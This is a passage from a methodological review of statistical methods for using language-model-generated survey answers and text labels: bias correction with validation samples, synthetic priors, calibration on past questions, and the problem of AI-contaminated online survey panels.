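| Personas from earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

Without correction, all four methods did worse than a crude baseline, which had an average error of 24.1%. The baseline reused each person's food intake from the day before and picked answers to the two opinion questions at random.

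Most of the large improvement in the last column comes from the 100 people. A random sample of people is unbiased without a model, so the corrected estimates should be compared with those from the human answers alone. By that comparison, the full correction reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, so 100 people plus a model gave less precise estimates than 70 people without one. With the best weight, the effective sample size grew by 1% to 14%, depending on the method and question. The best weights averaged only 0.15 for food, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the model contributed little to the final estimates.

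Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. On the food survey, the error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 600 or more for fine-tuning raised the error from about 1.2% to 3.0%. Fine-tuning on that many answers also raised the gain in effective sample size from 0.3% to 1.2%, but a gain that small cannot make up for removing hundreds of people from the validation sample.

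Researchers cannot use the same answers to fine-tune a model and to correct its errors. A model fine-tuned on certain people's answers will predict those people's answers unusually well, so its errors on them understate its errors on everyone else's. A similar problem can arise if researchers pick the model and prompt with the smallest estimated bias in the validation sample, as Ludwig and colleagues suggest. Splitting the sample, as Cummins recommends for simulated surveys, lets researchers use one part to choose the model and prompt and the other to correct the errors.

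Correcting the overall average does not necessarily correct group averages. When Krsteski and colleagues moved all the simulated food answers by the same amount, the error fell in six of seven groups, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher who needs results for a group has to validate enough cases from that group. The individual answers also stay as inaccurate as before, so a corrected dataset can't be relied on to represent realistic people. If answers to follow-up questions won't be corrected, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using the human answers for fine-tuning rather than correction.

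### Fully synthetic records

The correction compares real and model-generated values for the same case. If the model also invents the case, such as a forum post that nobody wrote, there is no real value to compare. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, avoid this problem by pairing each invented text with a real one. They show the model each real text in the collection and ask for a new one based on it. The model labels the invented texts, and human annotators label a small random share of the real ones.

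Byun and colleagues combine the data using the generalised method of moments, a standard technique in econometrics. A moment is an expression that should average zero at the correct value of the estimand. For an average θ, the expression is y − θ, taken over the texts with human labels. They add two moments for the synthetic average η. Both use the expression ỹ − η, where ỹ is the synthetic label, but one is taken over the synthetic partners of the human-labelled texts and the other over the partners of all the texts. They first estimate θ and η separately, then measure how closely the moments vary together and use this to refine the estimate of θ.

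For a simple average with one set of synthetic texts, the result works out to

θ = A − c × (B − C),

where A is the average human label, B is the average label of those texts' synthetic partners, C is the average over all synthetic texts, and c is the slope from a regression of y on ỹ.

Suppose annotators rate the politeness of 100 online requests at 3.2 out of 5 on average. The synthetic labels for these requests average 3.7, compared with 3.5 for all 5,000 requests, so the 100 requests were apparently a little politer than usual by chance. If c, the weight on the correction, is 0.5, the estimate becomes 3.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.1. If the model had rated every request one point lower, both synthetic averages would fall by one and the estimate would still be 3.1. The model's average error therefore doesn't affect the estimate. If the synthetic labels are unrelated to the human ones, c is close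 to zero and the estimate stays near the human average.

Byun and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using two kinds of regression for each. One task estimated how expressions of uncertainty affect the perceived politeness of requests on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Another estimated how a legislator's ideology relates to sponsoring bills on the economy. The method had the lowest mean squared error in all eight tests, and its intervals kept valid coverage. When few texts had human labels, it cut the mean squared error by more than half. Adding invented texts consistently gave better results than using only the model's labels for real texts. When Byun and colleagues adapted prediction-powered inference to use the invented texts, the texts helped slightly in three tests and not at all in the other five.

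Synthetic texts can improve an estimate about real ones, probably because each depends on the real text that prompted it and so works as an extra reading of that text. This method could not use a batch of texts generated from a single general prompt, because they would not be paired with real ones. Byun and colleagues also caution that very poor synthetic data bring little or no gain.

### Choosing the validation cases

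All these methods assume that the model's errors in the validation sample are typical of its errors elsewhere. Random selection from the full set of cases ensures this on average. Suppose a researcher validates only recent bills because they are easier to read. If the model's estimate of the gap between the parties is 2 points too large for recent bills and 8 points too large for older ones, subtracting 2 points still leaves it 6 points too large for the older bills. Krsteski and colleagues assume simple random sampling and treat the survey answers as the truth, but they point out that real surveys have non-response and need weights.

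Very small validation samples are risky because the interval formulas assume large samples. In the Congressional test, a validation sample of 125 bills lowered typical coverage to about 90%, and to between 84% and 86% in bad cases. The risk is especially high when errors are rare, because a small sample can miss them entirely. In the health example, where the model mislabels 5% of Democratic bills, a validation sample with 20 bills from each party has a 36% chance of containing no errors. The estimated correction and its standard error would then both be zero, and the researcher would report the wrong gap of about 10 points with too much confidence.

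Econometricians sometimes deal with measurement error by taking a second, independent measurement. Ludwig and colleagues note that a second prompt or model does not provide one, because its labels will be correlated with the first set. Methods for questions with no real data must rely on other assumptions.

### Concepts with no agreed true value

A validation sample also requires a measurement that the researcher would trust given unlimited time and money. Careful reading by trained people meets this standard for identifying the topic of a bill. For a more subjective concept, such as whether a speech is populist, experts may disagree about the correct label.

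Researchers could avoid the need for correction by defining the concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, which makes the plug-in estimate correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues object that every new prompt or model would then define a new concept, and it would be unclear whether studies that used GPT-5 had to be redone when GPT-6 was released. They also argue that this definition avoids the interesting question, because readers want to know about populism and care about a model's label only as a measure of it.

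Researchers sometimes define a concept by its measure, for example when they score the mood of a news story by counting words from a fixed list. A stored open-weight model with a fixed prompt would be as repeatable as a word list, which answers the objection about new models but not the one about what readers want to know. Readers can also inspect a word list and decide whether it captures the concept, but they cannot see why a model chose a label.

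Ludwig and colleagues recommend comparing the model's labels with researchers' or experts' labels and studying the disagreements, which can help clarify what the concept means. A researcher could also run the correction separately with each expert's labels and see whether the conclusion changes. Ludwig and colleagues add that having no trustworthy measurement even in principle is different from being unwilling to pay for one.

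### Contaminated human panels

The source of the validation data also matters. Many researchers get human answers from opt-in panels, which let anyone sign up online and earn money for each survey. Some members click through without reading the questions, and others may have an AI system answer for them.

If part of a validation sample comes from a model similar to the one under test, the correction removes only part of the real–synthetic gap. With a share c of such answers, the remaining bias is

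c × [β(Q) − β(P)].

Suppose 54% of adults favour a carbon tax and a model's estimate is 64%. If 6% of the validation answers come from such a model, the corrected estimate is 54.6%. If 41% do, it is 58.1%. The confidence interval does not reflect this error, because it is calculated as if all the answers came from people. The same problem occurs in text labelling if the people hired to check a model's labels use a model themselves without disclosing it.

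Careless or dishonest respondents are a long-standing problem. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 members of opt-in panels in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no, and 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. A researcher who used these responses to correct a model's estimate of a rare experience could easily turn a good estimate into a bad one.

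Only about 1% of the panel's written answers looked AI-generated. This figure is now two years old, and Mercer says that subtler AI answers may have gone undetected. It is also a plug-in estimate, based on labels that GPT-4o assigned to the answers. Those labels matched human ones for 89% of a test set of 1,200 answers, but Pew had refined the prompt on the same set. Pew also added the category for AI answers only after people had labelled the test set, so nobody validated that category separately.

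Careful screening may not catch a capable AI system. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than joining a managed panel and remaining there undetected. They also distinguish autonomous systems from people who use AI to help write an answer. One co-author works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Such help may be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text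 at an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

Estimates of how many survey answers come from AI differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026) reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 answers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot check. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who are probably more reliable than most.

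Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their tests and tried them on 211 people who took the survey in person. Of these, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so the rates don't show exactly how many respondents were AI. But both studies found by far the most suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk, which suggests that the choice of panel matters a lot.

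Zhang and colleagues also found that suspicious answers can change a result. They asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was significantly higher than among the people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer significant after they removed the suspicious answers.

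Removing bad respondents helps but does not turn an opt-in panel into a random sample. In Mercer's study, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless answering. Excluding those who failed the trap questions cut this to 1%. Keeping only people whose details matched a voter register raised it to 12%, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names. Every screening method also made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote less accurate. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, and screening put Harris ahead by 3 to 7 points, although Trump won. Bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner, which had hidden the panel's lean towards Harris.

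Random recruitment makes large-scale fraud much less profitable. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone with five fake accounts on opt-in panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel, which recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses, could earn about $22. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) reports that AI answers are almost nonexistent in face-to-face interviews, such as the General Social Survey's. Both kinds of survey are expensive, but a validation sample may need only a few hundred people.

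## Inference when there are no real data on the question

Sometimes researchers cannot collect even a few hundred real measurements. A campaign may need an estimate tonight, or a developer may want to know how people will rate an AI model released this morning. Researchers then have to learn about the gap between real and synthetic data from other sources, such as questions people have already answered or, for text labelling, the pattern of agreement among several models.

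### Widening the interval by past gaps

If a researcher knew that a model's estimate was never more than 7 points from the truth, a valid interval would be easy to calculate. The researcher would take the usual interval from the synthetic answers and extend it by 7 points at each end. Nobody knows the gap for a new question, but Tan and Zrnic propose estimating its likely size from past questions. In its simplest form, their procedure has four steps:

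1. Generate many synthetic answers to the new question and compute the usual interval from L to U, which misses the synthetic value β(Q) with probability α.
2. Use the same model and prompting method on T past questions, and record the absolute gap between the real and synthetic estimates for each.
3. Sort the gaps and take the k-th smallest, Δ, where k is (T + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. Here γ is the chance of error allowed for the gap.
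4. Report the interval from L − Δ to U + Δ, which covers the real value with probability at least 1 − α − γ.

Suppose a researcher has 19 past questions, and the 95% interval from the synthetic answers runs from 54% to 56%. If γ is 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th-smallest gap is 7 points, so the researcher widens the interval by 7 points on each side and reports 47% to 63%. The coverage is at least 85%, ignoring estimation error in the past gaps.

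The guarantee depends on an assumption Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability. A task is a quantity to estimate in a particular population. The tasks and their datasets are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Under this assumption, the new gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 gaps. It exceeds the 18th-smallest past gap only if it is one of the two largest, which happens 10% of the time. The synthetic interval fails another 5% of the time, so the total risk is at most 15%. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate and the researcher does not know how it works.

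Past surveys have sampling error too, so the researcher can only estimate the past gaps. The full procedure therefore computes a confidence interval for each gap, which uses part of the permitted error and widens the final interval. It also keeps the sign of each gap, so the final interval reflects the direction of the bias as well as its size. If the model had overstated support on all 19 questions, by between 1 and 8 points, the interval would run from 54 − 8 = 46% to 56 − 1 = 55%, making it 9 points wide instead of 16.

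The number of past questions limits the confidence level. A new gap is larger than all T past gaps with probability 1/(T + 1), which is 5% with 19 past questions. For 95% coverage overall, a researcher who allows a 1% chance of error in the synthetic interval leaves 4% for the gap, and so needs at least 24 past questions.

An interval from 47% to 63% is also not very informative. When opinion is evenly divided, a random survey of about 80 adults gives an 85% interval of the same width.

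### Tests on surveys and AI models

Tan and Zrnic tried the method on two American surveys and on ratings of AI models.

| Quantity estimated | Target coverage | Synthetic interval alone | Widened interval | Typical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings towards social and political groups | 85% | 3% | 97% | 30 points |
| Presidential approval: president's party and opposing party | 80% | 0% | 100% | 44 and 20 points |
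| AI models' win rates | 90% | 19% | 100% | 6.7 points |

The first test used the 0–100 election-study ratings that Bisbee and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3.5. Democrats, Republicans and independents each rated 11 groups, for a total of 33 tasks per survey. Tan and Zrnic measured the gaps between the synthetic and real averages in 2016 and used them to widen the synthetic intervals for 2020. The widened intervals contained the real average in 32 of the 33 tasks, compared with only one for the original intervals.

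The intervals are valid but very wide. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a random sample of about ten people would give an equally narrow interval. A researcher who has the 2016 survey could also use its real averages as forecasts for 2020, so the method is worth the effort only if it does better than that simpler approach.

In the approval test, the synthetic answers seem to have added nothing. Tan and Zrnic used GPT-4o to simulate answers for 12 survey dates in four regions. Real approval ranged from about 60% to 85% in the president's own party and from 3% to 17% in the opposing one. A researcher who simply reported those ranges, without the model, would have had intervals 25 and 14 points wide, while the method's intervals were 44 and 20 points wide.

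The AI test produced more useful intervals. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a model's win rate is how often people prefer its answers. Tan and Zrnic compared 280,737 human votes with the predictions of an autorater, a model trained to guess which answer a person would choose. They treated each of 73 models in turn as new and used the gaps between votes and predictions for the other models. A simpler version of the method predicts the win rate in the votes collected instead of the rate among all possible voters. Its intervals covered 91.8% of the results and were only 3.2 points wide. The method probably did better here because the autorater judged real answers and made similar errors for most models.

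The guarantee holds on average over questions and may not hold for a particular one. Suppose one question in ten concerns an unfamiliar policy on which the model is badly wrong. The intervals could miss the true value on every such question and still have 90% coverage overall. A researcher who knows that the new question is unusual cannot rely on the average coverage.

### How many people a model is worth

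Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, also calibrate on past questions, but they limit the number of synthetic answers instead of widening the interval afterwards. Fewer answers mean more sampling error and so a wider interval, which may then include the real value despite the model's bias.

To choose the number of synthetic answers, k, the researcher builds an interval for each past question from its first k answers and counts how many intervals miss the human average. The researcher increases k as long as the share of misses stays at or below half the permitted error, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The stricter limit is necessary because the human averages come from samples. An interval can miss the true value but still contain the survey's average, so the count is guaranteed to include only about half of the intervals that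 miss the true value.

With m past questions, the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − √(2/m), as long as the survey averages are equally likely to fall above or below the true values. For 200 questions and a 95% target, the guaranteed coverage is only 85%. This is a worst case, and in the researchers' tests the estimated miss rates stayed close to or below α.

An ordinary interval centred on a biased value cannot reach 95% coverage at any sample size. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply its width by √C, where C is greater than 1. For a yes/no question, the interval is

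b ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k),

where b is the share of synthetic respondents who say yes and s is the standard deviation of their answers.

Huang and colleagues also interpret the chosen k by analogy with the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. If the model contained κ people drawn at random from the population, and each query returned the answer of one of them, no number of queries could reveal more than the average opinion of those κ people. The ratio k/C estimates κ, the number of people the model is equivalent to.

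When opinion is evenly divided, κ is roughly 1.96² × 0.25 / g², where the gap between the model's answer and human opinion exceeds g on only about 5% of questions. A model with a g of 7 percentage points is worth about 196 people, and one with a g of 14 points is worth about 49.

Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and 412 mathematics questions that middle-school pupils had answered. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where its answers were about as informative as a random sample of 58 people. On the mathematics questions, every model's answers were only as informative as a sample of about 20 people or fewer, perhaps because models imitate pupils' mistakes poorly. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error is about 13 points for a random sample of 58 people and about 22 points for a sample of 20.

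These numbers describe a particular combination of model, prompt and question set, and the worst questions largely determine them. A model that is nearly perfect on 90 questions and badly wrong on 10 will get a low score at the 95% level. The calibration also requires a lot of human data. The opinion questions had answers from at least 32,864 people, so the method makes sense only for someone who already has a large archive of surveys and wants to reuse it for many new questions.

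### Opposite advice on sample size

Huang and colleagues warn against generating too many answers, while Tan and Zrnic recommend generating as many as possible. In Huang and colleagues' method, the interval's width comes entirely from sampling error, so generating too many answers makes the interval too narrow to allow for the model's bias. In Tan and Zrnic's method, the researcher adds that allowance separately, so generating more answers only makes the estimate more precise.

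The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the right k in Huang and colleagues' method grows in proportion to C. If a model is worth 58 people and C is 2, the researcher generates about 116 answers. The estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the interval extends about 13 points either side of it. If C is 200, the researcher generates 11,600 answers and the standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the interval is just as wide. With a large C, this method also amounts to generating many answers and adding a fixed allowance for the gap.

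More importantly, Huang and colleagues always centre the interval on the model's estimate, while Tan and Zrnic can shift it to correct a consistent bias. Tan and Zrnic's method should therefore give the shorter interval when a model's errors mostly go in one direction. Huang and colleagues' method also depends on the spread of the synthetic answers, which is often too small. If all 116 synthetic respondents agree, s is zero and the interval has no width. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used a more cautious formula that adds a term for this case.

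### When the model remembers the past questions

Both methods assume that the new question is typical of the past ones. A model's undisclosed training data can break this assumption, because the data may include published poll results for the past questions but cannot include answers to the new one. The gaps on past questions then partly measure how well the model memorised those results. This violates the leakage condition at the level of whole questions rather than individual texts.

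The effect could be large, since Verasight found much bigger errors on newer questions than on familiar ones. If the 18th-smallest gap in the earlier example were 2 points instead of 7, the researcher would report 52% to 58%. An error of only about 7 points would then put a true share of 48% well outside the interval. By Huang and colleagues' measure, gaps of 2 points would make the model equivalent to a sample of about 2,400 people, compared with 196 for gaps of 7 points.

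Tan and Zrnic offer an extension for tasks that are not fully exchangeable. The researcher gives each past question a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with more weight for those most like the new one, and uses a weighted quantile of the gaps. The guaranteed coverage then falls by a penalty. For each end of the interval, this is

Σ_i [w_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j)] × d_i,

where d_i measures how much the probability distribution of the gaps would change if past question i and the new question swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the two versions never overlap. Suppose the model remembers 10 of 19 equally weighted questions, and its gaps on those are always smaller than on the new one. The penalty for one end is then 10/20, or 50 percentage points, which reduces an 85% guarantee to 35% at most.

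The researcher cannot calculate this penalty, because d_i depends on the unknown gap for the new question. Choosing the weights is also difficult without knowing what the model saw in training. It is safest to use only past questions whose results appeared after the training data end or remain unpublished, but this can leave too few questions. With five usable questions, the new gap exceeds all the past ones with probability one in six, so no finite allowance can limit the risk of a larger gap to 10%.

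In a test that bears directly on this problem, Tan and Zrnic used the gaps between GPT-4o's estimates and real presidential approval rates in ten surveys up to December 2023 to construct intervals for two surveys from July and autumn 2024. Nine of the ten earlier surveys came before GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, and both later ones came after it. All eight intervals contained the real approval rates. However, GPT-4o was also far from the real rates in the earlier surveys, so it was evidently not repeating published results, and the intervals were wide enough that they could have contained the real rates even if its error had increased moderately. The election-study test doesn't settle the question either, because both of its surveys took place before GPT-3.5 existed.

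Huang and colleagues treat the model as a black box and acknowledge that users do not know how developers trained it, but their guarantee requires past and new questions to be random draws from the same collection. With either method, a researcher can compare the gaps on questions from before and after the cutoff. If the later gaps are larger, the earlier ones are a poor guide. Fixing the list of past questions before looking at the gaps also helps, because a researcher could otherwise get a narrow interval by leaving out the model's worst failures.

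### Several models in place of expert labels

When a model labels real texts, researchers can use several models to estimate how often each one is wrong, even if no expert has labelled any of the texts. The idea is easiest to see if each model is equally accurate on both kinds of text and the models make mistakes independently. Two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies

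2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of texts, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives model 1 an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. The equations would also hold if the accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30%, so the researcher has to assume that at least one model does better than guessing.

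Egami and Shin (2026) develop this idea into a method for regressions in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. They let each model have one error rate on texts that belong to the category and another on texts that do not. With three models, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each model and the category's true share. Three yes/no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply exactly seven independent numbers.

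The researcher then rescales each model's label. If a model correctly labels 90% of the texts in a category and wrongly labels 20% of the others, the rescaled value is

(label − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2).

This equals 1.14 for a yes and −0.29 for a no. It averages exactly 1 among texts that belong to the category and 0 among those that do not. Egami and Shin combine the rescaled values M₁, M₂ and M₃ as

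M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

and use the result in the regression in place of the true label. This combination has the same averages as a single rescaled label but is much less sensitive to small errors in the estimated rates.

In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, the method's 95% intervals covered the true value 94.8% of the time with three labels. Treating the majority vote of the three labels as the truth reduced coverage to 1.8%, and using a majority of 15 labels raised it to 53.8%. But Egami and Shin simulated independent errors, so these results do not test how well the method works when models make the same mistakes.

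### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers train the models on much of the same text. If three models mislabelled the same 20% of texts, they would always agree, and a formula that assumes independent errors would put their error rate at zero. Partly shared errors also make the estimate too low. If each model is wrong on 20% of texts and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.26, each pair agrees on about 76% of texts instead of 68%, and the formula gives an error rate of 14%. With a correlation of 0.36, it gives 12%.

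Mixing models from different families reduces shared errors less than researchers might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. With one method of reading the activations, errors had a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%), and with another method it was slightly higher.

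*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. This is a problem because researchers would usually choose the most accurate models available.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives much higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions, and suggests shared training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes. If three perfect forecasters each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be identical after every toss, even though none had made a mistake.

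Egami and Shin recognise the problem and require only that errors be independent among texts with the same true label and observed features. These features can include a text's length, style and difficulty, as well as the other variables in the regression. If every model makes more errors on long texts, for instance, the researcher can account for length.

Accounting for features of the text does not solve the problem of a misconception that all the models share. Suppose every model labels any speech that attacks "the elite" as populist, while experts would apply the label to only half of these speeches. Once the researcher accounts for the phrase, the models' errors are technically independent, because these speeches all get the same label. But the labels don't distinguish the populist speeches in this group from the others, and the method requires labels that do so for every kind of text.

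The same requirement rules out most silicon samples. If three models receive only a person's demographic profile, researchers cannot use their answers to distinguish between two people with the same profile but different opinions.

Egami and Shin suggest several ways to make independence more plausible. Researchers can choose models from different families, give them randomly chosen prompts, or sort the labels into at least three groups, with errors independent between groups but not necessarily within them. For example, two OpenAI models could form one group, two Anthropic models another and an open model the third. Human annotators could also form a group, even if they are less accurate than the models. They may be the most valuable addition because their mistakes are likely to have different causes from the models' mistakes, provided they don't see the models' labels or use a model themselves.

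With only three yes/no labels, researchers cannot test the assumption against the data, because there are as many unknowns as independent frequencies. Four labels give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six checks. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three labels and compare the results. Clear disagreement shows that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence, because an error common to all the models would affect every set in the same way.

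A test on real data gives some idea of how much shared errors matter. Egami and Shin used 1,412 online complaints from China, some of which accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing. They estimated how such an accusation affected whether officials reported the complaint to their superiors. With expert labels, the odds of a report were 65% lower for these complaints. Labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 or Llama 4 alone gave estimates ranging from 32% to 85% lower. Combining the three models' labels, without expert labels, gave an estimate of 57% lower.

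When Egami and Shin repeatedly resampled the complaints, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% to 57.2% for the individual models. The combined method's intervals still missed almost three times as often as they should have. Two of the three models came from OpenAI, so a more varied set might have done better. Intervals corrected with 500 expert labels contained the expert result 98.1% of the time, and Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least some expert labels when independence is in serious doubt.

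Researchers who have no real data on the question may have to settle for a range instead of a single estimate. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, who allow any dependence between the models' errors but require outside information about accuracy. If a model labels 30% of texts as populist and mislabels at most 10% of all the texts, the true share is between 20% and 40%. Adding more texts would not narrow this range, but it remains valid even if every model makes the same mistakes.

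## Using synthetic output as a Bayesian prior

Bayesian statistics is another way to use a model's answers when real ones are scarce. The researcher first states their beliefs about the estimand as a probability distribution, called the prior. They then multiply the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the estimand. The result, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the posterior. Misra proposes that researchers use synthetic data only to form the prior, never as observations.

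A prior for a yes/no question is equivalent to a set of imaginary answers. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good and give the posterior mean as

κ/(κ + n) × μ + n/(κ + n) × p,

where μ is the share of yes answers among κ imaginary people and p is the share among n real ones. A researcher might believe that 30% of adults favour a policy, and be as sure of this as if they had already asked 20 people. If 40 of 80 real people then favour it, the posterior mean is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%.

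A language model can supply the imaginary answers. Misra considers these answers subjective because researchers tend to rewrite a prompt until the output fits their expectations. In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) also conclude that synthetic data are prior knowledge, but their argument does not depend on prompting. They prove that synthetic data contain no more information about the population than the data used to build their generator, and the user of a language model does not know how much information those data contained. Dale and colleagues therefore expect researchers to justify synthetic data as they would any other prior.

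### Deriving the foundation prior

Misra starts with a researcher who has a prior π(θ) and synthetic data D_s, and who wants a new distribution ρ(θ) that takes some account of the synthetic data. The new distribution should stay as close as possible to the original prior. Misra measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(ρ ‖ π) = ∫ ρ(θ) log[ρ(θ)/π(θ)] dθ,

which is zero if the two are identical. The new distribution must also fit the synthetic data to a set degree, so the log-likelihood, averaged over ρ, has to reach a threshold C:

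∫ ρ(θ) log L(D_s | θ) dθ ≥ C.

To minimise the divergence under this constraint, Misra uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that measures how strongly the constraint pulls ρ away from π. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ(θ) to zero gives

log ρ(θ) = log π(θ) + λ log L(D_s | θ) + constant.

Taking exponentials gives the foundation prior:

ρ(θ) ∝ π(θ) × L(D_s | θ)^λ,

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". If the original prior already meets the threshold, λ is 0 and nothing changes. A stricter threshold requires a larger λ, and at λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule with the synthetic answers treated as real. In practice the researcher chooses λ directly, as a measure of trust in the model, and multiplies the foundation prior by the likelihood of any real data to get the posterior.

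The derivation takes the synthetic data as given, even though the researcher can influence them through the choice of prompt. A researcher who expects 45% support and keeps the prompt that returns 45% uses the same belief twice, once in π and again in D_s, and so becomes more confident in 45% without having learned anything. This counts against Misra's view that the formula need not deal with the researcher's influence because the data already contain it. A flat π, which treats every value as equally likely, at least avoids the double counting.

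### How much weight the synthetic answers carry

Suppose 700 of 1,000 synthetic respondents say yes, while 50 of 100 real people do. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is

(1 + 700λ + 50) / (2 + 1,000λ + 100).

The 1 and the 2 appear because a flat prior is equivalent to one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. The table also gives the 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true share.

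| λ | What the 1,000 synthetic answers count as | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 real answers | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 100 real answers | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 10 real answers | 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| 0 | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

As Misra points out, the strength of the prior depends on λ multiplied by the number of synthetic answers, so a small λ does not keep the synthetic data from outweighing the real data if the researcher generates enough answers. With 100,000 synthetic answers, 70% of them yes, and a λ of 0.01, the synthetic data again count as 1,000 real answers and the posterior mean returns to 0.68. The researcher can instead fix this product in advance. In a unit information prior, for example, the whole synthetic dataset counts as a single real observation.

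Readers can judge the product more easily than λ. In this example, the credible interval excludes 50% once the synthetic answers count as more than about 62 real ones. Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's answers to opinion questions were worth about 58 people, which is close enough to 62 that whether the researcher reports a majority could depend on which defensible weight they choose.

### Choosing λ

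Misra proposes averaging over many people's prompts, which here means averaging the resulting foundation priors. If the prompts produce different priors, the average is appropriately wider than the individual priors. Averaging does not remove errors that all the prompts share, and these may be large. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to state a likely value and a margin of uncertainty for each coefficient in several regressions. The errors in the stated values had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, rewordings and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 responses was no more accurate than using one. Prompts from different people would probably vary more than rewordings of one prompt, so Misra's version may work somewhat better.

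Researchers can also lower λ as a precaution when other reasonable prompts might have produced different data. Misra offers no formula for this, but says the choice should depend on how consistent and unbiased the model is, what the task requires, and how much real data would cost. Expensive fieldwork may force a researcher to rely on a model, but it does not make the model's answers more accurate, so the researcher should accept a wide interval rather than raise λ.

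If some real data are available, the researcher can calibrate λ by choosing the value that makes them most probable. The quantity to maximise is

m(λ) = ∫ L(D_r | θ) ρ(θ) dθ,

where D_r is the real data and ρ is the foundation prior for that λ. In the example with 700 of 1,000 synthetic answers and 50 of 100 real ones, the best λ is about 0.005. The synthetic answers then count as about five real ones, and the posterior mean is 0.51.

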